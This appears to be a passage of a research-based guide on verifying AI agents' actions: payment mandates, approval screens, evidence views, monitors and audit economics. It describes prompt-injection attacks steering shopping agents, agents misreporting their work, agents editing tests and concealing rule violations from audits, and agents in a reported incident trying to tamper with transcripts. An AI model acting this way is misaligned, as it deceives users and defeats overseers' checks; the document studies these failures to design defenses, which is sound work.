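All the signatures were genuine. Requiring several approvers didn't help, because they all relied on the same page. Their signing devices were separate from that page but showed the transaction in a technical form that is hard to interpret. A second program from another supplier could have decoded the transaction and shown that it wasn't a simple transfer. The public ledger recorded what the approvers had really signed, but by then the money was gone.

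The theft didn't involve an AI agent, but a company that lets an agent prepare large payments faces the same risk if its approvers can read the details only on one web page. At least one approver should check the payment with software that the page's supplier doesn't control.

### Who signs what in AP2

ASU can protect any kind of action, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is specifically for purchases. It defines signed permissions called mandates, which the shop and the payment companies verify before the money moves. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

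AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the first, the user is present and approves the final purchase. In the second, the user approves limits and leaves, and the agent completes the purchase alone.

| Document | What it fixes | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The items and the price | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Limits, such as a maximum price | Not needed | User |
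| Closed checkout mandate | Approval of this checkout | User | Agent |
| Closed payment mandate | The payee, amount and card for this checkout | User | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Whether the merchant accepted the order | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Whether the payment succeeded | Merchant's payment processor | Merchant's payment processor |

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user signs open mandates that let an agent buy one pair of gold sneakers in a certain size, from one shop, for at most 200 dollars. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The shop signs a checkout for 199 dollars, and the agent signs closed mandates for that purchase. The shop then checks the item against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payee and the amount, so a payment of 201 dollars would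 fail.

The user reads and approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model. The signature can come from the user's own key, but in one permitted arrangement the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf. In that case, a valid signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weak evidence in a dispute between the two.

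### What the signatures prove in a dispute

Suppose the user says she never ordered the sneakers. Under the AP2 specification, whoever examines the dispute does the following:

1. Verify the checkout mandate, including any limits the user set.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of that closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate and confirm that it refers to the same checkout.
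5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of that closed payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, the documents show what the merchant offered, that the payment was for this offer, and that the user's key or the agent provider's key signed either the purchase or limits that the purchase falls within. They don't show that the sneakers arrived or were what the user wanted. The specification leaves open who bears the loss and how long each company must keep the documents.

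The receipt also doesn't show whether the supplier has the money. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the receipt's status is "Success" or "Error", with no value for settled, reversed or refunded, so the user still has to check the card statement.

Kodathala and colleagues tried to get around AP2's limits by changing the payee, the currency or the form of the amount, and every attempt failed. They did find two weaknesses in how developers might use AP2. The sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the software checks the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on the screen. A total budget also works only if the developer's software keeps a record of earlier purchases. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget can together exceed it.

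AP2 may change as it becomes a standard. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is taking over its development. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies involved in a payment see information about what the consumer authorized.

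### The European rule on confirmation codes

European payment law had a similar requirement before AI agents began to shop. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, a 2018 regulation requires the code that confirms a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while confirming, and changing either one invalidates the code. In the invoice example, a code for 900 euros to account 417 would not work for a payment to account 582.

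The rule covers less than an AP2 mandate because it doesn't link the code to the items. An agent could order the wrong sneakers from the right shop at the right price, and the code would still be valid. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a screen that showed only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed everything. Those attacks included harmful emails as well as payments, so the difference for payments alone may be smaller.

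The European rule is stricter in another respect, because it requires a code tied to one amount and one payee. A user who signs an open mandate for "at most 200 dollars" hasn't seen the final amount and may not know which of several permitted shops will receive the money, so an open mandate can't replace that code.

### Steering the agent while the signatures stay valid

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a possible attacker and states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible." It relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026), Louck, Dvir and Stulman showed how much damage is possible without those limits. They used text in product listings to mislead AP2's sample shopping agent, which lets the user confirm the purchase but sets no limits.

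| What the attack achieved | Success rate | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved another customer's payment method | 90% of 50 attempts | Comparing the account it asked for with the one that is logged in |
| The signed cart contained an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% of 50 attempts | Comparing the cart with the listing |
| The agent chose the more expensive of two suitable products | 73.3% of 90 attempts | Comparing the choice with the cheapest product that meets the request |

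AP2's checks caught none of these three attacks. The first happens before a cart exists, so no mandate covers it. It revealed a label for the card rather than the full card number, and all the customers in the test were fictional. In the second, the cart was wrong but the signatures on it were valid. In the third, even the cart was accurate, because it listed a real product at its displayed price.

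The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both small, inexpensive Google models. The first two are each the highest from three rounds in which the researchers improved the attacks. The third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. Across 17 Google models, the third attack succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top of that range at 67.1%. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which often checked the product claims or suggested another option. Google's consumer assistant rejected the misleading text in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when it found the text on a web page.

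Google accepted the first problem as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper appeared.

### Checking the cart against the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which adds a check for each attack. To protect payment methods, the agent gets a single-use token for the logged-in user instead of naming an account, so it can't request anyone else's card.

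To protect the cart, the shopping agent saves each listing when the user sees it, and the software compares the signed cart with the saved copy. It rejects changed prices, wrong totals, payments to a different merchant and items that weren't displayed. These two checks stopped the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase in the tests. A user who doesn't trust the agent would want the merchant or a separate program to save the listings instead.

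The cart check accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks of the third kind, as expected, because they matched the listing. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, the ones where the user hadn't stated a budget.

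Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget avoids these interruptions without weakening the protection. But the rule requires no confirmation when there is a budget, so a manipulated choice within that budget would apparently pass. The rule also can't detect an attacker who promotes a bad product at the lowest price.

Ordinary AP2 limits would have prevented some of the damage. The researchers applied a list of permitted payees and a maximum price to the results of related attacks on 27 models. The list blocked all 634 payments to the wrong merchant, and the maximum price blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither limit stopped the 597 carts in which the attacker added an item without changing the total. Only comparing those carts with the listing would reveal the added item. A user who lets an agent shop alone should therefore name the permitted shops, the acceptable products and a maximum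 close to the expected price. She should also compare the order with what she asked for while she can still cancel it.

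## Showing evidence to users

Many of these checks end with a person looking at a screen, and a poor display can make good evidence easy to miss. A better display starts with the item itself, such as the sent email or the bank's entry, rather than a description of it. Showing more text isn't enough, since most readers of the altered logs described earlier didn't notice the changes.

### Building a raw-data view

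A raw-data view is a small program that fetches an item from wherever it is stored and displays it without rewriting it. It works like this:

1. The program takes the item's identifier, such as a message number, file path or payment reference, from the agent's log or report.
2. It fetches the item from the mail provider, the disk or the bank, through a read-only login that the agent can't use.
3. It displays the fields that determine the action's effect. For a message, these are all the recipients, the text and the attachments. For a file, they are the full path and the changed lines, and for a payment, the payee's account, the amount and the status.
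4. If it can't fetch a field, it displays "not available" and the reason.
5. It puts the agent's summary in a separate box and labels it as the agent's words.

The program should also list everything the account sent during the run, because the agent may supply the identifier of a different item. The list can reveal messages the agent left out of its report.

The fourth step matters because a blank field is ambiguous. "Blind copy: none" means the provider returned an empty field, while "blind copy: not available" means someone else may have received the message.

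### A screen for one sent message

Suppose the agent reports that it emailed the final contract to Dana. The view might look like this:

| Field | What the mail provider returned | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| To | dana@northgate.example | Same as the saved contact |
| Copy and blind copy | None | |
| Sent | 5 March, 10:02 | During the agent's run |
| Text | "Hi Dana, here is the final contract." | |
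| Attachment | contract-final.pdf, hash 5e0b | Differs from the final contract on the user's disk (a91c) |
| Delivery | Not available, because this login can't read the delivery log | |
| Other messages sent during the run | 1, to info@harbor.example | Not in the agent's report |

Below the table, a separate box shows the agent's summary, "I emailed the final contract to Dana", labeled "written by the agent, not checked".

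The recipient is right, but the attachment isn't the final contract, although its file name and the email text suggest it is. The user can click the attachment to open the provider's stored copy. The delivery row shows that Dana's receipt of the message is still unconfirmed. The other message may be harmless, but the user can now open it and decide.

Fixed rules produce every entry in the last column, so no language model has to interpret the email.

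### Source text or an AI's explanation

Reading the source takes longer than reading a summary, so a designer might want to have a second AI explain whether the claim is true. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested how this affects people's judgment. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer in a word search, and the third had a language model's explanation.

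| What people saw | Average time | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before it and the 30% share of wrong answers. The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers along with nearly every correct one. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did.

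The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a balanced explanation might do less harm. But an agent's summary of its own work is often as one-sided as those justifications.

People who saw only passages rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for those who had the full article. For answers that combined several facts, people did better with the full article than with the explanation. A raw-data view should therefore show the important fields and link to the whole item.

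### HANSEL's live evidence pages

A web agent may visit many pages before it answers, which makes its evidence harder to display than a single email. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the pages containing evidence for the answer. In 96 recorded tasks, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages, of which only 2.2 contained such evidence.

HANSEL gives the agent's log to a language model, which selects the relevant pages and passages. HANSEL then opens those pages live in its own window, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the passages in red. If a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches in nearby Highland Park, the user can see the wrong town in the search box and correct it there, with the other filters still in place.

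The model found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked.

Fourteen people then each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a comparison interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also included the agent's step-by-step log. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer.

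| | HANSEL | Comparison interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when participants answered correctly | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Right answers | 46 of 56 (82.1%) | 42 of 56 (75.0%) |
| Right answers when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The differences in time and confidence are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy isn't. HANSEL probably saved time because people didn't have to repeat the agent's searches. They finished half of their successful HANSEL tasks without opening another browser, compared with 2 of 42 using the other interface.

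HANSEL can also reveal when an answer has no evidence. In one recorded run, a user wanted the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from general knowledge without finding a source, so HANSEL would have no page to display. Since the model sometimes misses a page, an empty screen is a reason to check the answer rather than proof that the agent made it up.

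HANSEL still depends on the agent's log, so it can't find a page that the log omits. It also shows live pages, which may have changed since the agent's visit. If a price has changed, for example, the user would need a copy saved during the run to know what the agent saw.

### Faster checks and more confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

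In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display of steps, summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. A raw-data view of the cart would have shown the discrepancy.

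The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, since people can miss a step that went wrong when the plan looks sensible.

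For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the ordinary display and linked each item to the log and screenshots:

| | Checklist added | Ordinary display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 35 of 48 (72.9%) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 230 seconds | 271 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

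The study was small, and the time saved could be due to chance. The paper's detailed figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist because people using the ordinary display rejected two correct results. The checklist may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more.

One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark beside it. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They couldn't tell what the agent had failed to look for, and one said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Some participants used the browser available with both displays to redo the task themselves, which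 may have made the results for the two displays more similar.

HANSEL's results mostly agree with these. People using it were faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate. HANSEL provides stronger evidence that a better display saves time. Its live pages also let people see the website itself instead of check marks based on the agent's log. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL gave two more right answers out of 28, too few to show that live pages help people catch errors.

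The HANSEL study doesn't report confidence separately for people who were wrong, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about false confidence. But some of its participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps.

A designer can reserve the green check mark for facts that a program has checked against an outside source, and label everything else "reported by the agent".

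### Choices the agent didn't mention

A raw-data view helps with claims that the agent makes, but the user may also need to know about a choice that the report doesn't mention. For example, an agent that analyzes a survey might drop all incomplete answers, which changes whom the results describe. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduce AgentMonBench, which tests whether an AI monitor can find such choices in software work and point to the evidence. It has three sets of 100 examples:

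| Set | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Important behavior in a program that the task description doesn't specify, because the researchers deleted that requirement |
| SilentSwap | Five changes that contradict the task description but pass the program's existing tests |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision in a real coding session that the user later objected to, based only on what came before the objection |

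The researchers also tested a program that organizes the evidence by grouping log entries or pieces of code from the same activity, linking related groups and keeping a reference to each source. In FeedbackTrace, the eight monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the ordinary log, and in 37% to 61% when they read the organized version.

Every session in that test contained a choice worth reporting. In practice many won't, so the researchers gave three of the monitors 50 sessions with such a choice and 50 without. With the organized evidence, the results were:

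| Monitor | Flagged when there was a choice to report | Flagged when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alerts would be of little use. If one session in ten contained such a choice, only about one alert in four would be right even with GLM-5.3.

Better access to the evidence wouldn't prevent most of these failures, because the monitor usually had the relevant evidence in view but failed to recognize what mattered. This was true of 69% to 81% of the failures examined in the first two sets and all of those in FeedbackTrace.

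A monitor can still catch a misleading claim that a hurried reader would accept. In one case, a coding agent reported that all four checks of a connection to an outside service had passed. The checks had passed, but the program had reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. When the researchers added a review step based on the organized evidence, the agent found this and told the user that the live connection was still untested. The researchers ran each of five such cases only once with the review and once without, so these examples don't establish how often the review works.

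A view could list such choices under the raw data and link each one to its evidence. The list should be short, because people stop reading alerts that are usually wrong.

### Why people approve almost everything

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This may mean that users approve some requests without much thought, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do seem to think about some decisions, though they may also reject a plan because they want changes. Both figures concern approval before an action, which is a different task from checking a report afterward.

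A test with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of careless approval. In each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, which decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that testers refused.

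Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, but they are consistent with the idea that approving becomes a habit.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and they knew someone was evaluating them. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result.

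The classifier does worse on harder cases. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of these misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. The article warns against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. Like some of the inspectors described earlier, the classifier receives only the agent's tool calls and the user's messages, not the agent's explanations.

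### What a better approval screen can change

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more information helps people refuse harmful requests. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can detect the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

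Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
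| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the example, the last screen quotes the user's instruction, states that the attachment contains data from the full invoices, and links that statement to the log entries that support it. It leaves the user to decide whether the request is a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. With either screen, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain.

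The statement's accuracy also depends on the program that writes it. In a separate test, that program detected 107 of 120 violations, and a person who trusts it would probably miss many of the other 13. People may also be less alert in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than in this study.

### When accurate data mislead

Even a screen that displays only true data can give a false impression. Kodathala and colleagues included several such tricks in their tests of approval screens, such as a field whose name imitates one of the screen's own labels. The same problems can affect a view of finished work, and each has a fairly simple remedy:

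| What can mislead the user | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Important text is invisible or lies below the visible part of the screen | Convert the content to plain text, mark hidden parts, and keep the recipient, amount and attachments in fixed rows at the top |
| A name or address looks like a familiar one | Display the full address or account number, have the program compare it with saved contacts, and mark new ones |
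| An extra recipient is easy to overlook | Put each recipient, including blind copies, on a separate line and display the total |
| Text from the item looks like part of the screen | Let only the program write labels, and display fetched text in a different style |
| The screen has too much detail | Begin with the few fields that determine the effect, and put the rest behind a link |
| The data are out of date | Display the time when the program fetched them |

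These remedies don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to verify, but they often made people trust the agent more by making it seem transparent.

In the example of Dana's contract, the program could therefore interrupt the user about the wrong attachment and offer a button that opens both versions side by side. It doesn't need to interrupt her about the recipient, which matches. If it interrupted her for every field, she would probably learn to dismiss the warnings, much as Claude Code's users seem to approve requests out of habit.

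## Choosing checks by cost and by what they miss

Running every check on every report would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. The table compares the main checks. "No figure" means none of the studies measured that check's cost.

| Check | Delay | Storage | Setup work | User time | Privacy exposure | Who must be honest | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
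| Receipts signed by the harness | 12 ms per reply | No figure | A rule for each tool, to extract counts and names | No figure | Small, unless the operator keeps the raw outputs | Operator, harness and tools | Wrong data from a tool, or a record the operator falsified |
| Second record outside the harness | About 1 ms per model call | 1.08 times the harness's log at best, 2.78 times in the test | About 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 per log format | No figure | The recorder holds every message to and from the model | Whoever runs the recorder | A false final tool output, or actions elsewhere |
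| Receipts signed by the service | Under 1 ms, without network delay | 467 bytes per receipt | Each service must adopt it, and none is known to have done so | No figure | Outsiders can count how often one token used a service | Service, key registry and log | Missing receipts, or services outside the scheme |
| Witnessed web session | 1.0 to 15.5 seconds | No figure | A witness, arranged beforehand | No figure | The witness sees the fields that the vendor reveals | Website and witness | A second payment, or a later reversal |
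| Direct inspection | No figure | Up to a full copy of the data | A success condition for each task | 33 to 46 seconds per claim | The checking program reads the data, as does the provider of any AI inspector | The system that stores the data, and the checking program | Copied data, or changes that the agent later undid |
| Approval of one exact action | 3.5 ms, plus the wait for a person | No figure | A gateway on a separate computer | 23 to 39 seconds per decision | The gateway's operator sees each action | The gateway and its approval page | A problem that the approver overlooks |

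These figures come from small tests on different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The user times are from people who checked claims against science articles or judged permission requests. Looking up a bank payment might be quicker.

The clearest difference in cost is between programs, which take milliseconds, and people, who take half a minute or more. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, 45 seconds costs about 38 cents, while Basu puts the extra cost of a NabaOS check at zero. A more expensive check isn't always better. In the same test, asking the model every question twice and flagging any differences added 3 to 5 seconds and 3 cents per request, but caught only 45% of the errors and raised false alarms on 12% of the correct replies.

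Keeping a log is much cheaper than reading it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the Hugging Face incident. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though some of the money went to analyzing the agents' message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so an ordinary session would cost far less to analyze.

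Better evidence often exposes more private data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a full log may reveal sensitive information, while a summary may leave out what someone needs to dispute an action. It suggests giving users, auditors and affected outsiders different views of the same record, linked by one identifier for each action. Figuera puts only hashes of the request and response in Sello's receipts, partly to limit what even the agent's owner can reconstruct from them.

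### When a check pays

A check pays if

chance of a false report × loss avoided × detection rate > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are false, a check catches 90% of the false ones, and catching one avoids a $500 loss. The check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9 per report. If the loss is only $20, the check is worth up to $0.36, slightly less than the value of 45 seconds of the user's time.

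The 2% is roughly the rate of severe cases in public coding sessions, and nobody has measured the rate for emails or payments. The rate also depends on the task. In OverclaimBench, more than half of the long file reviews ended in a misleading report. At that rate, even a $20 loss would justify a check costing almost $10.

The loss a check avoids can be much smaller than the total loss. If an agent sends $500 to the wrong account and the bank can recover only $100, a check after the payment is worth up to $1.80, compared with the full $9 for the same check before the payment.

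### Flags among 10,000 reports

The rule above ignores false alarms, which also take time. Suppose a program with NabaOS's reported rates, 91% detection and 4% false alarms, checks 10,000 reports of which 2% are false:

| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 182 | 392 | 574 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 9,408 | 9,426 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 182 of the 574 flags, about 32%, are right. The 2% comes from coding sessions and the other two rates come from replies that Basu constructed, so the result is an illustration, not a forecast.

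Flags that are usually wrong can still save a lot of work. A person could examine the 574 flagged reports in about 7 hours at 45 seconds each, while all 10,000 would take 125 hours. If a false report causes a $20 loss and a second check catches 90% of false reports, checking a flagged report is worth up to $5.71, because the chance that it is false is 32%. Checking an unflagged one is worth about 3 cents. So it makes sense to run a cheap program on everything and have a person look at what it flags, provided the person doesn't rely on the same evidence as the program.

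### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample can show whether an agent's reports are generally reliable. If 2% of them are false, each check has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 50 checks all find nothing is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of finding at least one false report. Raising that 64% to 95% takes 149 checks, or 165 if each check catches only 90% of false reports.

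If 50 checks find no false reports, the true rate could still be almost 6% by the same 95% standard. Sampling also misses most false reports. If 200 of 10,000 reports are false, a sample of 149 would catch about three.

Finding rare errors takes much larger samples. If one report in a thousand is false, a company must check 2,995 reports to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. A company that worries about a single disastrous payment should therefore check every large payment and use sampling only for the small ones.

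### When an agent can hide what it did

The sampling arithmetic assumes that checking doesn't change the agent's behavior. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, October 2026) drops that assumption. It models an agent that can break a rule and choose how much effort to put into hiding it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but lead to more concealment of the rest, so the audits can catch a smaller share of the remaining violators.

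An example with invented numbers, in points of the agent's training reward, shows how. The agent earns 0 points for obeying the rule and loses 20 if it is caught breaking it. Hiding a violation lowers its reward by 4 points and cuts the chance that an audit finds the violation from 100% to 25%.

| What the agent gains by breaking the rule | Audits of 20% of runs | Audits of 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
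| 5 | Openly 1, hidden 0: breaks the rule openly | Openly −7, hidden −2: obeys |
| 10 | Openly 6, hidden 5: breaks the rule openly | Openly −2, hidden 3: breaks the rule and hides it |

Tripling the audits stops the first agent but leads the second to hide. The chance of catching the second agent falls from 20% to 15% (a quarter of 60%). Someone who saw only the number of violations found would probably overestimate how well the audits had worked.

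A larger penalty can solve the problem. With a 200-point penalty, auditing only 15% of runs makes both agents obey, because even a hidden violation that gains 10 points would then bring a net loss of 1.5 points on average. But if the agent can destroy all the evidence by giving up the same 4 points, hiding the violation nets it 6 points regardless of the audit rate or the size of the penalty.

Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn beforehand which runs the auditor will pick, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. When an agent can easily destroy the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from breaking the rule, for example by giving credit for stopping.

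They apply this to the Hugging Face incident. The agents' message board dealt mostly with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents earned nothing by stopping, and the penalty they expected, disqualification, could take away no more than the task's credit. An unauthorized attempt was therefore never worse for them than giving up. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so the authors think the failures were that the penalty was too small and that the grading method was fixed in advance, which made it worth spying on.

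*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a penalty takes away the reward for any cheating that a monitor detects. Training favors hiding if the monitor detects hidden cheating less often than open cheating and the difference exceeds what the agent loses by hiding. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, and the agent loses 0.1 points by cheating and another 0.1 by hiding it. On tasks that the agent can't solve honestly, the penalty then eliminates cheating only if the monitor catches more than 80% of the hidden cases.

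Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, cautions that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction and doesn't prove that deployed agents behave this way. There is some evidence that agents think about getting caught. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents cheated on coding tasks, for example by editing the tests against instructions, and a third of those that cheated considered whether anyone would catch them. The paper also notes that at least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

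Penalties after deployment may do little to deter agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The evidence is thin because a single agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 punishments. But the paper plausibly explains the result by noting that an agent acts on its instructions, so a punishment that doesn't change them may not change what it does.

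Ordinary users can't set penalties in a model's training, but they can keep the evidence where the agent can't reach it and wait until the agent has finished before choosing which reports to check. Both measures also help with honest mistakes, which penalties wouldn't deter. A random sample finds these as well as it finds deliberate false reports.

### Checks that share a source

Two checks that each miss 10% of false reports would together miss 1%, or 2 out of 200, if their misses were unrelated. If both failed for the same reason, they would still miss 20 out of 200.

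Suppose a payment tool wrongly returns "paid". The harness signs a receipt with that result, a second recorder saves the result on its way to the model, and an AI judge reads the log and finds the agent's report accurate. All three checks rely on the same result from the tool. The bank's own record would be the first independent evidence of whether the payment was made.

To find such overlaps, the user can trace each check's data to where it first entered the system and count checks with the same origin as one. Signing the data separately doesn't make its source independent. *Agentic process evidence* describes a design in which a collector signs an agent's session logs with a key that the agent's tools can't reach. But if the collector takes those logs from the transcript that the harness keeps, any false entry in the transcript ends up in the signed evidence.

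Checks can also share an account or a password. In the first version of Dai and colleagues' system, both recorders used the same database login, which the harness inherited, so the harness could have added entries under the independent recorder's name. None of the five harnesses did. The researchers later gave each recorder its own login and confirmed that the database refused a forged entry. A company has the same weakness if one administrator controls the agent, its logs and the approval gateway.

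### Changes after a check

A check shows only what was true when it ran. Suppose a coding agent's work passes every test at 3:00, the agent makes one more change at 3:05, and the release program publishes the newest version at 3:10. The test result is accurate for the 3:00 version, but the program released a different one. Similarly, the agent might email an edited copy of a contract after a user approved the original in a shared folder, or a script the agent scheduled might change a file an hour after the inspection.

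There are three ways to deal with this:

- Tie the check to the exact content. The release program publishes only the commit that passed the tests, and the mail gateway sends only a file with the approved hash.
- Remove the agent's access before the check, including any scheduled scripts and saved passwords, and restore it only when the user no longer depends on the result.
- Check again when it matters. A payment that is pending on Monday needs another look after it should have settled, and again if the supplier says the money never arrived.

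Some checks happen too late to prevent harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that restoring a code repository doesn't recall a message the agent has already sent. It recommends concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that are unusually uncertain, or that affect other people.

Public documentation rarely shows that designers have planned for this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Logging or monitoring was clearly visible in 37, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could stop the agent, and only 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a mistake. They chose documents with detailed technical descriptions and looked only at what was public, so some of the systems may have controls that the documents don't mention.

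### A personal email assistant

Most mistakes in personal email are cheap, but nobody can take back a sent message. The user should therefore check the risky messages beforehand and sample the rest:

- Let the assistant read and send email but not delete it, if the provider offers that choice.
- For messages with an attachment, a new recipient or anything about money, have the assistant save a draft. The user opens the draft on the provider's website, reads it and sends it herself.
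- Once a week, open the sent folder in a browser that the assistant doesn't control, and compare ten messages chosen at random with what it reported.
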